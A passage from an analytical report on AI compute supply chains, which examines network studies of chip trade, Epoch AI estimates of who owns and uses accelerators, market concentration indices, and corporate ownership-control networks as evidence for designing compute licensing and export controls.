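They then ran a program that sorts actors into communities with many ties inside and fewer between them. Modularity measures how well the communities separate. It is near 0 if they have no more internal ties than chance would give them, and approaches 1 if they are almost separate. The whole network scored 0.416, and 55.4% of ties ran between communities. Google, Nvidia and Meta were each in a different community. OpenAI and Microsoft shared one with AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic shared one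 with Amazon. Another contained DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, along with the United States, presumably because regulation counts as a tie.

Hubs can form a club even when community detection places them in separate communities. In the four-hub market of the previous section, every hub is tied to every other, yet the best division puts each hub in a community with its own five customers, for a modularity of 0.52. Community detection is sensitive to which customers each hub has, and a handful of ties between hubs hardly affects it.

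The communities are more useful for spotting companies that link them. Within the compute slice, Nvidia has 165 partners outside its own community. AMD comes next with 48, Microsoft and Google have 46 each, and TSMC has 27.

Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, and Anthropic and Google in 44. Meta and Amazon both have long-running supply ties with Nvidia. These lasting ties are mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to write rules around a stable core, but a tie can persist on the map while its terms change. In April 2026, documents in the dataset described the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership as no longer exclusive and visibly weakening, yet the map still recorded a partnership. Ties between famous firms can also look more durable because they get more coverage, while a supply contract between two obscure firms may get one press release and then no further coverage for years.

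### Trade between countries

Customs data avoid the bias towards famous companies. *Analysis of the structure and robustness of the global semiconductor trade network* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses data on trade between more than 200 economies to map separate networks for chip materials, chipmaking equipment and finished components in 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2021.

Different economies lead in each network. Japan, the United States and the Netherlands dominated equipment exports throughout the 14 years, while other rankings changed considerably. By 2021, the leaders in finished components were Taiwan, South Korea and mainland China, which had overtaken Taiwan in total semiconductor exports. Mainland China also rose from fourth to first in betweenness in the materials network between 2007 and 2017.

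Li and colleagues also simulated attacks by removing economies one at a time, starting with the biggest traders, until less than 10% of the original trade remained. In the 2021 networks, this took six removals out of 58 economies for materials, six out of 48 for equipment and nine out of 96 for components. When economies were removed at random, it took 39, 33 and 67 removals respectively. Equipment required six targeted removals in all four years.

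The simulation doesn't allow for rerouting, so these results don't forecast what a coordinated embargo would do. When an economy is removed, all its imports and exports disappear, and nobody finds another supplier. The equipment figure shows that more than 90% of the trade involved at least one of the six biggest traders. This is a rather striking sign of core–periphery structure, because the other economies traded very little with one another. But it is weak evidence of leverage, since an economy can be among the six because it buys a lot.

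Other simulations show the same general pattern. NSPDI's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025), from researchers at the University of Virginia, found that removing the top 10% of trading countries fragments the trade networks of many key materials. Zhang and Zhu's *Analysis of the global trade network of the chip industry chain* (2023) studied core–periphery structure and robustness in chip trade. Li and colleagues compare the two sets of results and report that both studies found the upstream networks more fragile under targeted attack than the downstream ones.

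*Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Hillrichs and Wölfl, 2025) comes closest to identifying a core group of countries. It divides chip-related trade in 2022 into 72 products and finds that only nine countries were consistently among the top three suppliers: China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and Malaysia. Concentration varied widely by product. Exports of photographic plates had a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 4,000, with Japan selling more than 60%, while resistors had an HHI of about 600.

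The nine also depend on one another. Taiwan, South Korea and China, the three largest exporters of finished chips, run deficits in chip-related trade with the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, largely because they buy their equipment there. Hillrichs and Wölfl argue that a country that imports most of its chips from a supplier can still have bargaining power if it sells that supplier something essential. Mutual dependence gives coalition members a reason to stay on good terms, but China is one of the nine, so a control aimed at it would have to disrupt trade within the core.

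The unweighted rich-club ratio probably can't show whether the nine form a rich club. Li and colleagues' components network has 24% of all possible ties, even though it includes some very small economies. The large traders probably nearly all trade with one another, and would do so in a scrambled network too, which would keep the ratio near 1. A useful test would have to use the value of trade, so the disagreements over weighted null models would apply here too.

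### Power from a different layer

Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, argue against looking for power in one network at a time. They mapped four networks, covering design, materials, production equipment and assembled chips. They used 2019 trade data for the last three. Customs data don't cover design, so for that network they counted how often each country's semiconductor patents cited patents from other countries between 1956 and 2019.

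The paper concludes that no state is central in two or more of the four networks. This depends on a strict definition of "central", since the paper's own figures show that the United States and Japan lead in design and are also among the three biggest equipment exporters. But a country's importance does vary between networks. The United States accounted for only 13% of trade in assembled chips, so a map of that trade alone would make it look like a secondary player.

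They use the telecoms firm Huawei to show why this is misleading. When the United States first restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, Huawei could still buy from foundries in Taiwan and South Korea. In 2020 Washington extended the restriction to foreign-made chips produced with American software or technology. The foundries needed these, so they stopped supplying Huawei. US strength in design had given Washington leverage over chips made and sold entirely outside the United States.

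The opposite happened to Japan when it tightened export procedures in July 2019 for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Reports at the time said Japan made as much as 70% of one of them, the hydrogen fluoride used in chipmaking. South Korea bought more from China and built up its own purification capacity with help from Japanese firms. By 2021 its chip exports were within about 1% of their 2018 peak. Other Japanese firms moved production abroad to get around the rules. Beaumier and Cartwright argue that the firms had been central, rather than Japan itself.

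That is a serious problem for any map whose nodes are countries, because such a map shows where production is today but not how easily it could move.

### How customs data lose sight of accelerators

Trade statistics use a common system of product codes, and the international version stops at six digits. Hillrichs and Wölfl note that six-digit codes cannot separate GPUs from CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Li and colleagues use the broader heading 8542, which covers all integrated circuits and makes up 84% of their trade in finished components. An AI accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars and a batch of cheap washing-machine controllers can therefore add to the same edge in the network. European statistics are more detailed but cover only trade that involves a European country.

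Many accelerators also cross borders inside servers. Customs officers class a server as a computer, under heading 8471, which is not among the codes in Li and colleagues' network. A chip may therefore appear in the data when it leaves the factory but not when an assembler ships the finished server.

Intermediate stops can also make these maps misleading. In Beaumier and Cartwright's hydrogen fluoride data, Japan bought 99% of its supply from China, purified part of it and sold it on to South Korea. South Korea therefore appears to depend on Japan, and its dependence on China shows up only when the chain is traced back another step. Japan at least processed some of what it bought. If a trading hub merely passes along a crate of accelerators, the same goods can produce two edges and make the hub look like both a major consumer and a major supplier. An analyst cannot match what came in to what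 went out because the product codes are too broad.

A jump in chip imports might come from a new data centre, a phone factory or a reseller. This ambiguity is an especially serious problem for compute controls, because resale through third countries is one of the main things a regulator wants to detect.

Customs data also omit domestic transactions and anything that isn't a physical good. They don't record a foundry's sale of a chip to a data centre in the same country. When a chip designed by Nvidia ships from Taiwan to Malaysia, they show an edge between those two places but not Nvidia's role. When a developer rents accelerators in another country, no goods cross the border, so the data don't include the rental. The rental edges that reached OpenAI at Abilene would be missing from every trade network described here.

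### Buyers and suppliers by name

Databases of business relationships come closer to what a regulator needs. *Role of Japanese Firms in the East Asian Electronics Industry* (Iyetomi, Arai and Ikeda, 2026) uses a commercial database from S&P to build a network of suppliers and customers in electronics, along with the car and aerospace industries. The network's largest connected part has 15,292 firms and 27,751 supplier-to-customer links.

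The network is very sparse, with an average of 3.6 links per firm. Firms with many suppliers tend to have slightly fewer customers (the rank correlation is −0.26, against 0 when the numbers are shuffled). A rich-club test usually adds a firm's suppliers and customers together, so it treats big buyers and big sellers as the same kind of hub, although a licensing rule would treat them differently.

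Iyetomi and colleagues then looked for a bow-tie, a pattern in directed networks that has a core and two wings. The core is the largest set of firms in which every member can be reached from every other by following links from supplier to customer. The wings are the firms that supply the core and the firms it supplies. Judging by the country shares they report, the core has about 1,150 members, or 7.5% of the network. Taiwan has the most, followed by China, the United States and Japan.

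This group is a core of sorts, but a poor target for compute controls. Its largest industry is car parts, with 12.5% of the members, just ahead of semiconductors. By definition, it also excludes any firm that has no supplier in the network, however many others depend on that firm. A toolmaker at the start of a supply chain would be in the supplying wing, along with firms whose loss would have little effect.

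The clusters look sharper than in the news-based map. Modularity is 0.747, which Iyetomi and colleagues call exceptionally strong, but sparse networks score high even when their ties are random. A standard approximation for the best score in a random network is (1 − 2/√N)(2/z)^(2/3), where N is the number of nodes and z is the average number of ties per node. For this network it gives about 0.66. The clusters are therefore probably real, but the gap between 0.66 and 0.747 measures their strength better than the raw score does.

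The largest cluster has 2,896 firms, including chipmakers, telecoms and cloud companies. In it, Iyetomi and colleagues found 17 "connector hubs", including Amazon and Samsung. These are firms with more than ten ties inside their own cluster and a reasonable spread of ties outside it. The threshold for spread is fairly low, since a firm with 12 ties inside its cluster and 3 in one other cluster would meet it. Still, a list of 17 named firms is closer to something a regulator could use than a ranking of countries is.

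Iyetomi and colleagues left out the ties in the S&P database that were inferred from shipment records, because a shipment may reflect a one-off transaction instead of a stable production link. That makes sense for a study of industrial structure, but a study of chip diversion would need to include those ties, because export-control agencies want to find resellers who buy servers once and pass them on.

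### Running the missing test

Cen and colleagues' five analyses do not include a normalised rich-club coefficient. Li and colleagues, Hillrichs and Wölfl, Beaumier and Cartwright, and Iyetomi and colleagues don't calculate one for their networks either. They show that ties and trade are concentrated, but this evidence doesn't establish whether the hubs of compute supply form a rich club.

Cen and colleagues have published their dataset, so somebody could run the test. A sensible version would go roughly as follows:

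1. Keep only established supply ties between companies, with tags for semiconductors, compute or hardware.
2. Decide whether subsidiaries such as DeepMind and Google Cloud count as one firm or several, and try it both ways.
3. Merge all the months, so that each supplier–customer pair has a single edge. Otherwise the most written-about pairs would count dozens of times.
4. Calculate the rich-club ratio, using scrambled networks in which every firm keeps both its number of suppliers and its number of customers.
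5. Repeat the calculation year by year, and again without the ties that rest on a single document.

The year-by-year results would show whether the same firms stay in the rich club. If all types of tie are included, the rich-club ratio is unlikely to be informative about the largest hubs. Google has 1,345 ties and Nvidia 1,163 in a network of a few thousand actors, so the two would also be linked in almost every randomised version of the network. Limiting the data to compute supply should help, as should looking at firms somewhat below the top.

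The seeds are a harder problem and can bias the result in an unexpected direction. Suppose a real network has 100 ties between hubs, 200 between a hub and a small firm, and 100 between small firms. Half of all tie-ends belong to hubs, so random pairing would also put about 100 of the 400 ties between hubs, and the ratio is 1.

Now suppose researchers search for the hubs by name, and each search has an even chance of finding any given tie. A tie between two hubs can turn up in either hub's search, so they find 75 of the 100. They find 100 of the 200 ties between hubs and small firms, and suppose they find 10 ties between small firms by accident. Their map has 185 ties, and hubs hold 250 of the 370 tie-ends. Random pairing would put 250² / (4 × 185), or about 84, between hubs. The map has 75, so the ratio is 0.89.

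So searching for the hubs can make them look as if they avoid one another, even though it finds ties between hubs more reliably than any others. This happens because ties between small firms are missing, which leaves hubs with a larger share of the remaining tie-ends and so increases the number of hub-to-hub ties expected by chance. If accidental finds were common enough, the bias would go the other way. A ratio slightly above or below 1 from the current dataset would therefore mean very little.

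The best remedy is to add more firms to the search. Cen and colleagues say that adding a seed firm only requires changing the search settings, and the program then goes back to November 2022 automatically. Adding TSMC, ASML, the three memory makers, Broadcom, AMD, Oracle, CoreWeave and the main server assemblers would cover most of the chain that leads to a data centre like Abilene. It would also make sense to add search words such as "supplier", "order" and "customer", because the current ones are better suited to finding deals that companies like to announce.

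## Evidence from counts of chips and market shares

Supply maps show who deals with whom but rarely how much changes hands. Chip counts give quantities but don't record ties between companies, so they can't show a rich club on their own. They do give a rough idea of how much compute a rule would cover if it applied only to the largest owners.

### Counting chips that buyers don't disclose

Few large buyers publish how many accelerators they own, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from the sellers' accounts. For Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the total, it estimates how many chips of each model the company sold and then divides them among buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives enough detail to trace the calculation for a single buyer.

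Financial analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products made up 88% of that revenue, and Microsoft presumably buys few gaming cards, so it accounted for about 21% of data-centre revenue. Hyperscalers also seem to pay 5–10% less than smaller clouds. If buyers with half the market get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys (1 − 0.5d)/(1 − d) times as many chips as the average dollar. This ratio is 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount, so Microsoft's 21% of data-centre revenue corresponds to roughly 22% of the chips.

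Epoch then checked the shares against capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025. That seems unlikely for a company spending so heavily on AI, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%.

Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts them by dividing Broadcom's revenue by an estimated price per chip. CoreWeave is the easiest case because it publishes its power capacity and, for some years, its number of GPUs. Epoch's chip count for CoreWeave implies 2025 revenue of about $4.9 billion, compared with the $5.1 billion the company reported.

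The least certain part of this evidence is who ends up owning Nvidia's chips. Nvidia sells much of its hardware through server makers and distributors, and says in its annual filing that it estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders and other records. So even Nvidia is partly guessing where its chips went, and Epoch's figures are uncertain for the same reason.

Epoch runs its models thousands of times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and reports the median and the range containing the middle 90% of results. These ranges can be too narrow. In an earlier estimate, You and colleagues put the number of Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed by the end of 2025 at between 2 and 3 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the estimate fell to about 1.4 million once Epoch used Amazon's disclosures.

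### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

The five US hyperscalers owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about 25%, and Chinese companies together had just over 5%. Epoch AI later calculated the five hyperscalers' share as 71%. Epoch's estimate for China was 1.16 million H100-equivalents, according to a New York Times report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

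| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of about 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| (of which Google) | 5 million | 25% |
| Chinese companies, declared purchases | 1.16 million | 6% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.2 million | 16% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others. It includes dozens of "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI), computing projects backed by governments outside the United States, companies that buy chips for their own use, and research laboratories. It probably also includes most of the chips smuggled into China, which Epoch separately estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

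China's declared stock consists mainly of about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips bought through official channels and about 710,000 of Huawei chips. The Huawei figure is based on the chips' rated speed, which may overstate their actual performance. H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed and do not account for differences in memory and software.

The estimate of the hyperscalers' combined share is more robust than the estimate of Google's share. Epoch's 90% range for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, around an estimate of almost 4 million. Across that range, with everything else unchanged, Google's share rises from about 22% to 27%. The five hyperscalers' share rises only from about 70% to 72%, because any change in Google's chips also changes the world total.

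According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI treats the company that appears to control a chip as its owner, without applying strict legal criteria. For instance, outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, but Epoch counts all of its chips as xAI's. The dataset can show how much compute a licensing rule for named companies might cover, but not how much is in countries whose governments cooperate, because it doesn't record which country the chips are in.

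### Owning chips and using them

The largest owners of AI chips are not always the largest users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
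| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Google owns nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI rents, yet DeepMind may well have less available to it than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and that much of Meta's runs the systems that choose which posts and advertisements to show users.

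The five developers' estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of all the chips sold. Some of the chips sold had not yet been installed. Probably only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes, which would put the five developers' share between 38% and 51%.

A control that applies to owners of compute reaches OpenAI and Anthropic only through their rental contracts. It would also cover much compute unrelated to frontier models.

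Some of the large owners also rent from one another. Epoch mentions deals in which Meta rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and SpaceX rents capacity to Google. xAI rented from Oracle until at least 2024. That makes five ties out of 21 possible pairs among the seven largest owners Epoch names (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX). If "rich" means owning many chips, the raw rich-club coefficient is 0.24. The true figure could be higher, since Epoch wasn't trying to list every deal. Nobody seems to have counted these companies' rental ties to everyone else, so there is no null model to compare the coefficient with.

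### What licensing five owners would cover

The coverage calculation is short. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the total, the world has about 20 million. Five owners with 71% hold 14.2 million, which leaves 5.8 million outside. (The first step doesn't confirm the total, because Epoch got the 25% by dividing by that total in the first place.)

Covering 71% of the world's AI compute by licensing five companies sounds impressive. Whether it is enough depends on what the control is for.

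If controls are meant to deny compute to China, a diversion of 100,000 H100 chips would matter. It would be 0.5% of the world total, far too small to notice in Epoch's figures, but 9% of China's declared stock. Diverting the same number of newer chips would matter more, because Epoch counts 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Abilene as about 250,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1.25% of the world total and 22% of China's declared stock.

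Licensing the five largest owners would do little to stop chip smuggling, because smugglers seem to get most of their chips through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. The five matter more for rentals. Renting 1% of their capacity to Chinese customers would provide 142,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 100,000 diverted H100s. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is already an Oracle cloud customer. A denial policy therefore needs one rule for rentals by the five and another for hardware sales to everyone else.

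The five companies look much better suited to monitoring the largest training runs. Adding CoreWeave and SpaceX raises coverage only from 71% to 78%, but those seven companies own nearly all the compute in the table of developers. The main gap would be developers in China.

The rule would be less reliable for smaller runs that are still dangerous. Epoch estimates that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, at once, so each would need a few tens of thousands of H100-equivalents at most. Some of the smaller clouds in the "everyone else" row could presumably host one. Rules for seven companies might therefore miss a new run on GPT-4's scale, even if they covered the next record-breaking model.

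An international cap on training is harder still. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. The 5.8 million H100-equivalents outside the five hyperscalers could form about 360,000 such clusters. Nobody would split them all up that way, but even 1% of them could form 3,600. The share of chips covered is therefore almost irrelevant to the cap, which depends on whether inspectors can find the rest.

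### Concentration layer by layer

Akimitsu uses one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), to measure concentration in several layers of the supply chain. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

| Layer | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
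| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 |

The differences are large enough to hold even if the data contain a good deal of error, which matters because several of the chip figures come from market analysts. The OECD notes that competition authorities have mostly studied cloud services and AI models, and it sees a need for more work on the layers further upstream, where the index is highest.

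The cloud score suggests a competitive market, which seems to conflict with Epoch's finding that five companies own 71% of the AI chips. Part of the explanation is that the score covers three firms and Epoch's figure covers five. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 63% of the cloud market, or 29%, 20% and 13% respectively. The squares of those shares are 841, 400 and 169, which add up to the score of 1,410. Akimitsu leaves out firms too small for the source to list, so the score is a minimum. If ten equal firms held the rest of the market, they would add only about 140.

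The same sum for AI chips is lower. Google's 25% contributes 625. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 11.5%, which adds 132. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle hold the rest of the five-firm share, 34.5%. An even split among them would add about 400, for a total of about 1,150, while a split of 18%, 12% and 4.5% would raise the total to about 1,250. By this index, ownership of AI chips is slightly less concentrated than the general cloud market. The five-firm share is high because there are five big owners, none of them much larger than all the others.

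The two markets also include different companies. Synergy measures what businesses spend on cloud services of all kinds. Meta owns more than a tenth of the world's AI compute but is missing from that market because it has no cloud division. Google ranks third in cloud but first in chips, partly because it keeps so much compute for itself.

Results for accelerators depend on the unit. Akimitsu cites an estimate that one firm supplies 86% of them, and that share alone would give an HHI of about 7,400. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses H100-equivalents and includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. On that basis, Nvidia supplied 65.5% and Google 21.6% in the last quarter of 2025, and the HHI is about 4,800. Both scores are well above 1,800, but a buyer's chances of finding a substitute look better on the second measure.

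### High concentration without leverage

Akimitsu warns that a large share need not bring market power if new firms can enter easily or buyers are powerful. The HHI is a poor guide to leverage for a similar reason, because it doesn't measure whether buyers have substitutes. If one seller has 90% of a market and its rivals have idle factories, the HHI is above 8,100, but a buyer refused by the leader can quickly order from a rival. If ten equal sellers are all sold out for the next year, the HHI is only 1,000, but a buyer that loses its supplier can't get anything from the others during that time.

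Lithography has a high score and no substitute, so the index happens to be right there. In cloud computing, however, leverage depends on the customer's size. A start-up that wants a thousand chips can try dozens of neoclouds. OpenAI uses 1.74 million H100-equivalents and could not replace its providers that way, since CoreWeave's entire stock would cover only half of that. Supply was also tight in 2026, when hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30%.

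Cloud providers have leverage over the largest developers, who matter most for monitoring frontier training, but much less over a small customer who wants chips for a front company. The HHI for cloud services, 1,410, does not capture this difference.

Buyers can have power too. Nearly four-fifths of Google's compute is in its own TPUs, so Nvidia would have trouble dictating terms to it. But one industry analyst whom Epoch cites thinks Google still has to buy large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs.

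### How quickly the shares change

The hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Some of the apparent steadiness within the group comes from the method, because most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025 and Epoch had to extend them. Nvidia's disclosures suggest that the trend may already be reversing. In the quarter to January 2026, its five largest customers still provided slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, but revenue from its other customers was growing faster.

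A change of that kind would show up quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the chips in Epoch's end-of-year count had been sold within the past year. If the stock tripled again in 2026, to 60 million, and the five hyperscalers bought 60% of the new chips, their share would drop from 71% to 64% in a single year. Even if their share stayed at 71%, a rule covering those five companies would reach the same percentage of the stock, but the amount it missed would triple from 5.8 million to 17.4 million.

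The three leaders' combined share changes more slowly in the general cloud market. Synergy Research Group found that it rose by one percentage point a year between 2023 and 2025, and CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts it at 67%. Within the group, Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Amazon's share fell three points in a year while Google's rose three. Such shifts can leave the HHI almost unchanged. In the last quarter of 2025, the three shares were 28%, 21% and 14%, which gives an HHI of 1,421, almost the same as in the quarter before.

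Rankings change more just below the leaders. CoreWeave had almost no cloud revenue in late 2023 and was among the ten largest providers two years later, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch notes that Nvidia invests in neoclouds partly to stop a few hyperscalers from dominating its market.

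Developers are also starting to buy chips. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs directly from Broadcom, with about a gigawatt's worth due in 2026. Epoch converts that to roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would equal about 1.4 million H100s, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic would then be one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, but a licensing list based on 2025 figures would omit it. SpaceX, also a developer, has agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

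Sales of custom chips are also growing quickly. UBS's *Can AI infrastructure spending sustain market confidence?* (2026) reports that Broadcom's quarterly revenue from AI chips more than tripled to $16.7 billion. This growth weakens any control that relies on Nvidia alone, because each TPU replaces an Nvidia sale with a Broadcom one. It weakens controls further upstream much less, because Broadcom, like Nvidia, orders its chips from TSMC.

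## Evidence from company ownership records

The chip counts in the previous section show how many accelerators a company such as Oracle or CoreWeave has, but not who owns the company or the buildings where the chips run. Ownership records provide some of this information, which matters to regulators because several compute controls depend on a buyer's ultimate parent. These records are also the basis for the best-known claim that a small, tightly linked group controls much of the world economy.

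### The arithmetic of control

A shareholder gets a share of a company's profits and votes. The share of profits is proportional to the stake, but control isn't, because whoever has more than half the votes can usually decide everything.

Suppose A owns 60% of B, and B owns 60% of C. A's economic interest in C is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. But A can outvote B's other shareholders, so A decides how B votes its 60% of C. Majority control passes down the chain, even though nearly two-thirds of C's profits go to other investors.

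The gap between ownership and control widens as the chain gets longer. If each company owns 51% of the next, after five steps the first company has an economic interest of only 3.5% in the last but still controls it. *The Architecture of Power* (Glattfelder and Battiston, 2019) describes how the Italian businessman Marco Tronchetti Provera gained control of Telecom Italia around 2004 through a pyramid of companies. Each euro his family invested controlled more than 26 euros of market value. Someone could use the same structure to control a data centre while appearing to own very little of it.

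Two firms that own 30% and 25% of a company can control it jointly with 55%, though neither controls it alone. In *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009), Glattfelder and Battiston applied this idea to 48 national stock markets. They ranked shareholders by importance, added them to a group one at a time, and counted a company among the group's holdings once the group owned more than half of it. (The US 50% Affiliates Rule, covered in a later section, also uses a 50% threshold.) Adding stakes together only makes sense if the owners would vote together, and a share register doesn't record whether they would.

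Even with a complete list of owners, the answer depends on how one converts shares into control. Suppose a third firm owns the remaining 45% of D.

| Owner of D | Stake | Proportional rule | Majority rule | Relative rule | Chance of being pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 30% | 30% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| Second firm | 25% | 25% | 0% | 18% | 33% |
| Third firm | 45% | 45% | 0% | 57% | 33% |

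The majority rule gives all the control to an owner with more than 50%, and D has no such owner. The relative rule squares the stakes before comparing them, so the largest owner counts for more. The last column uses a measure from voting theory, which assumes that the owners join a coalition in random order and counts how often each one takes it past 50%. Any two of these three firms have a majority, so the second to join always does this. Each firm is second a third of the time, so by this measure a 25% stake gives as much control as a 45% one.

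Pannone, Abeltino and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI*, prefer to measure control by which shareholders are pivotal in coalitions. They argue that fixed majority thresholds miss much of the control that passes through intermediaries, especially when companies own shares in one another. Their method repeatedly simulates coalitions at each level of the ownership chain. One version assigns control only to the investor at the top, while another also assigns some to the funds and holding companies in between.

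They applied it to two Italian companies, the bank UniCredit and the energy company Enel, and concluded that control of both came from a small set of linked intermediaries as well as the ultimate owners. Because the calculation starts from one target company, it would suit a regulator who wants to know who controls a particular data centre. But it needs a fairly complete list of shareholders, which the regulator may not have.

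### A core in the world economy

In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) tried to measure control across the world economy. They used the 2007 edition of Orbis, a commercial database with about 37 million companies and people in 194 countries and roughly 13 million ownership links. From it they selected 43,060 multinationals, defined as companies holding at least 10% of the shares of firms in more than one country. They then traced every chain of shareholding down from these companies and up to their owners, which produced a network of 600,508 companies and shareholders with just over a million ownership ties.

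They next calculated how much revenue each owner could influence:

control of i = sum over every company j that i owns shares in of C(i, j) × (revenue of j + control of j)

C(i, j) is the share of control that i has over j under whichever rule applies. If companies B and C each have revenue of 100, the proportional rule gives A 60 from B and 36 from C, or 96 in total. The majority rule gives A the full 200.

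This formula greatly overstates control when companies own one another in circles, because it counts the same revenue many times. In an example from Vitali and colleagues, six firms are worth 1 each, but the uncorrected formula values one firm and its control at 55. Their algorithm reduces this to about 4.7 by removing the links that lead back to a firm before calculating its control. It also limits outside owners' claims on a circle to the part that the firms in the circle don't own themselves.

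The network has a bow-tie structure, the pattern that Iyetomi and colleagues looked for among electronics suppliers. Here the links are shareholdings, so every member of the core owns part of every other, directly or through other companies.

| Part of the network | Members | Share of multinationals' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the core | 5,616 | 2% |
| Core | 1,318 | 19% |
| Companies the core owns | 324,561 | 60% |
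| Side branches | 131,511 | 13% |
| Separate small networks | 137,502 | 6% |

The core had 1,318 members according to the paper's figure and supplement, though one sentence in the paper gives 1,347. About three-quarters of the ownership of core firms belonged to firms in the core.

Control was far more concentrated than revenue. The top 737 shareholders, 0.6% of all shareholders, held 80% of the control over the multinationals' total revenue. They included 147 multinationals in the core, which together held 38% of the control. Vitali and colleagues call these 147 firms a "super-entity". The result changes little with the rule used to assign control: the majority rule gives the 38% figure, the proportional rule gives 151 firms with 40%, and the relative rule gives 122 firms with 37%.

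### Is the core a rich club, and does it act like one?

Vitali and colleagues suggest that their core could be a generalised rich club, with control replacing degree. They had two good reasons for not calculating a rich-club ratio. Degree ignores the size of stakes and indirect ownership, and the usual method of randomly rewiring links would produce impossible portfolios. For example, an investor who swapped 10% of a small company for 10% of a large one would need a much bigger budget. But without a null model, nobody can tell how much of the 38% would arise by chance.

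The core is also less dense than its name suggests. Its 1,318 firms have 12,191 links among themselves, 0.7% of the possible number. That is about 2,500 times the density of the whole network, but most pairs of firms in the core have no direct link.

The ranking also does not identify chokepoints. Walmart was at the top by revenue but had no control in this sense because it owned no shares in other multinationals. A chipmaker that everyone depends on would also score zero if it owned no such shares. The fifty highest-ranked shareholders include no chip or cloud companies.

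The main objection is that financial institutions make up 115 of the 147 firms in the core and account for 35 of the 38 percentage points. Many of them invest other people's money. Index funds buy whatever is in the index, and the fund companies say they don't vote as a bloc, according to BloombergQuint's *The Hidden Dangers of the Great Index Fund Takeover*. The list of top shareholders gives this objection some support. The Depository Trust Company, in 39th place, keeps securities on behalf of banks and brokers and has no say in how the companies are run.

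Vitali and colleagues reply that large holders are at least in a position to exert control, by voting or by talking privately with managers. They cite mixed evidence on whether funds do so. Fidelity's fund supported shareholder proposals that management opposed only 33% of the time, while eleven other funds averaged more than 60%. They acknowledge that no study has shown the super-entity acting as a bloc.

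In their 2019 paper, Glattfelder and Battiston write of "influence" instead of control, and say their study can't prove that investors use it. They still take it seriously, arguing that an investor that owns a slice of the entire market can't easily sell its shares when a company disappoints, so it has more reason to use its votes. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies, and could cast 40% within two decades.

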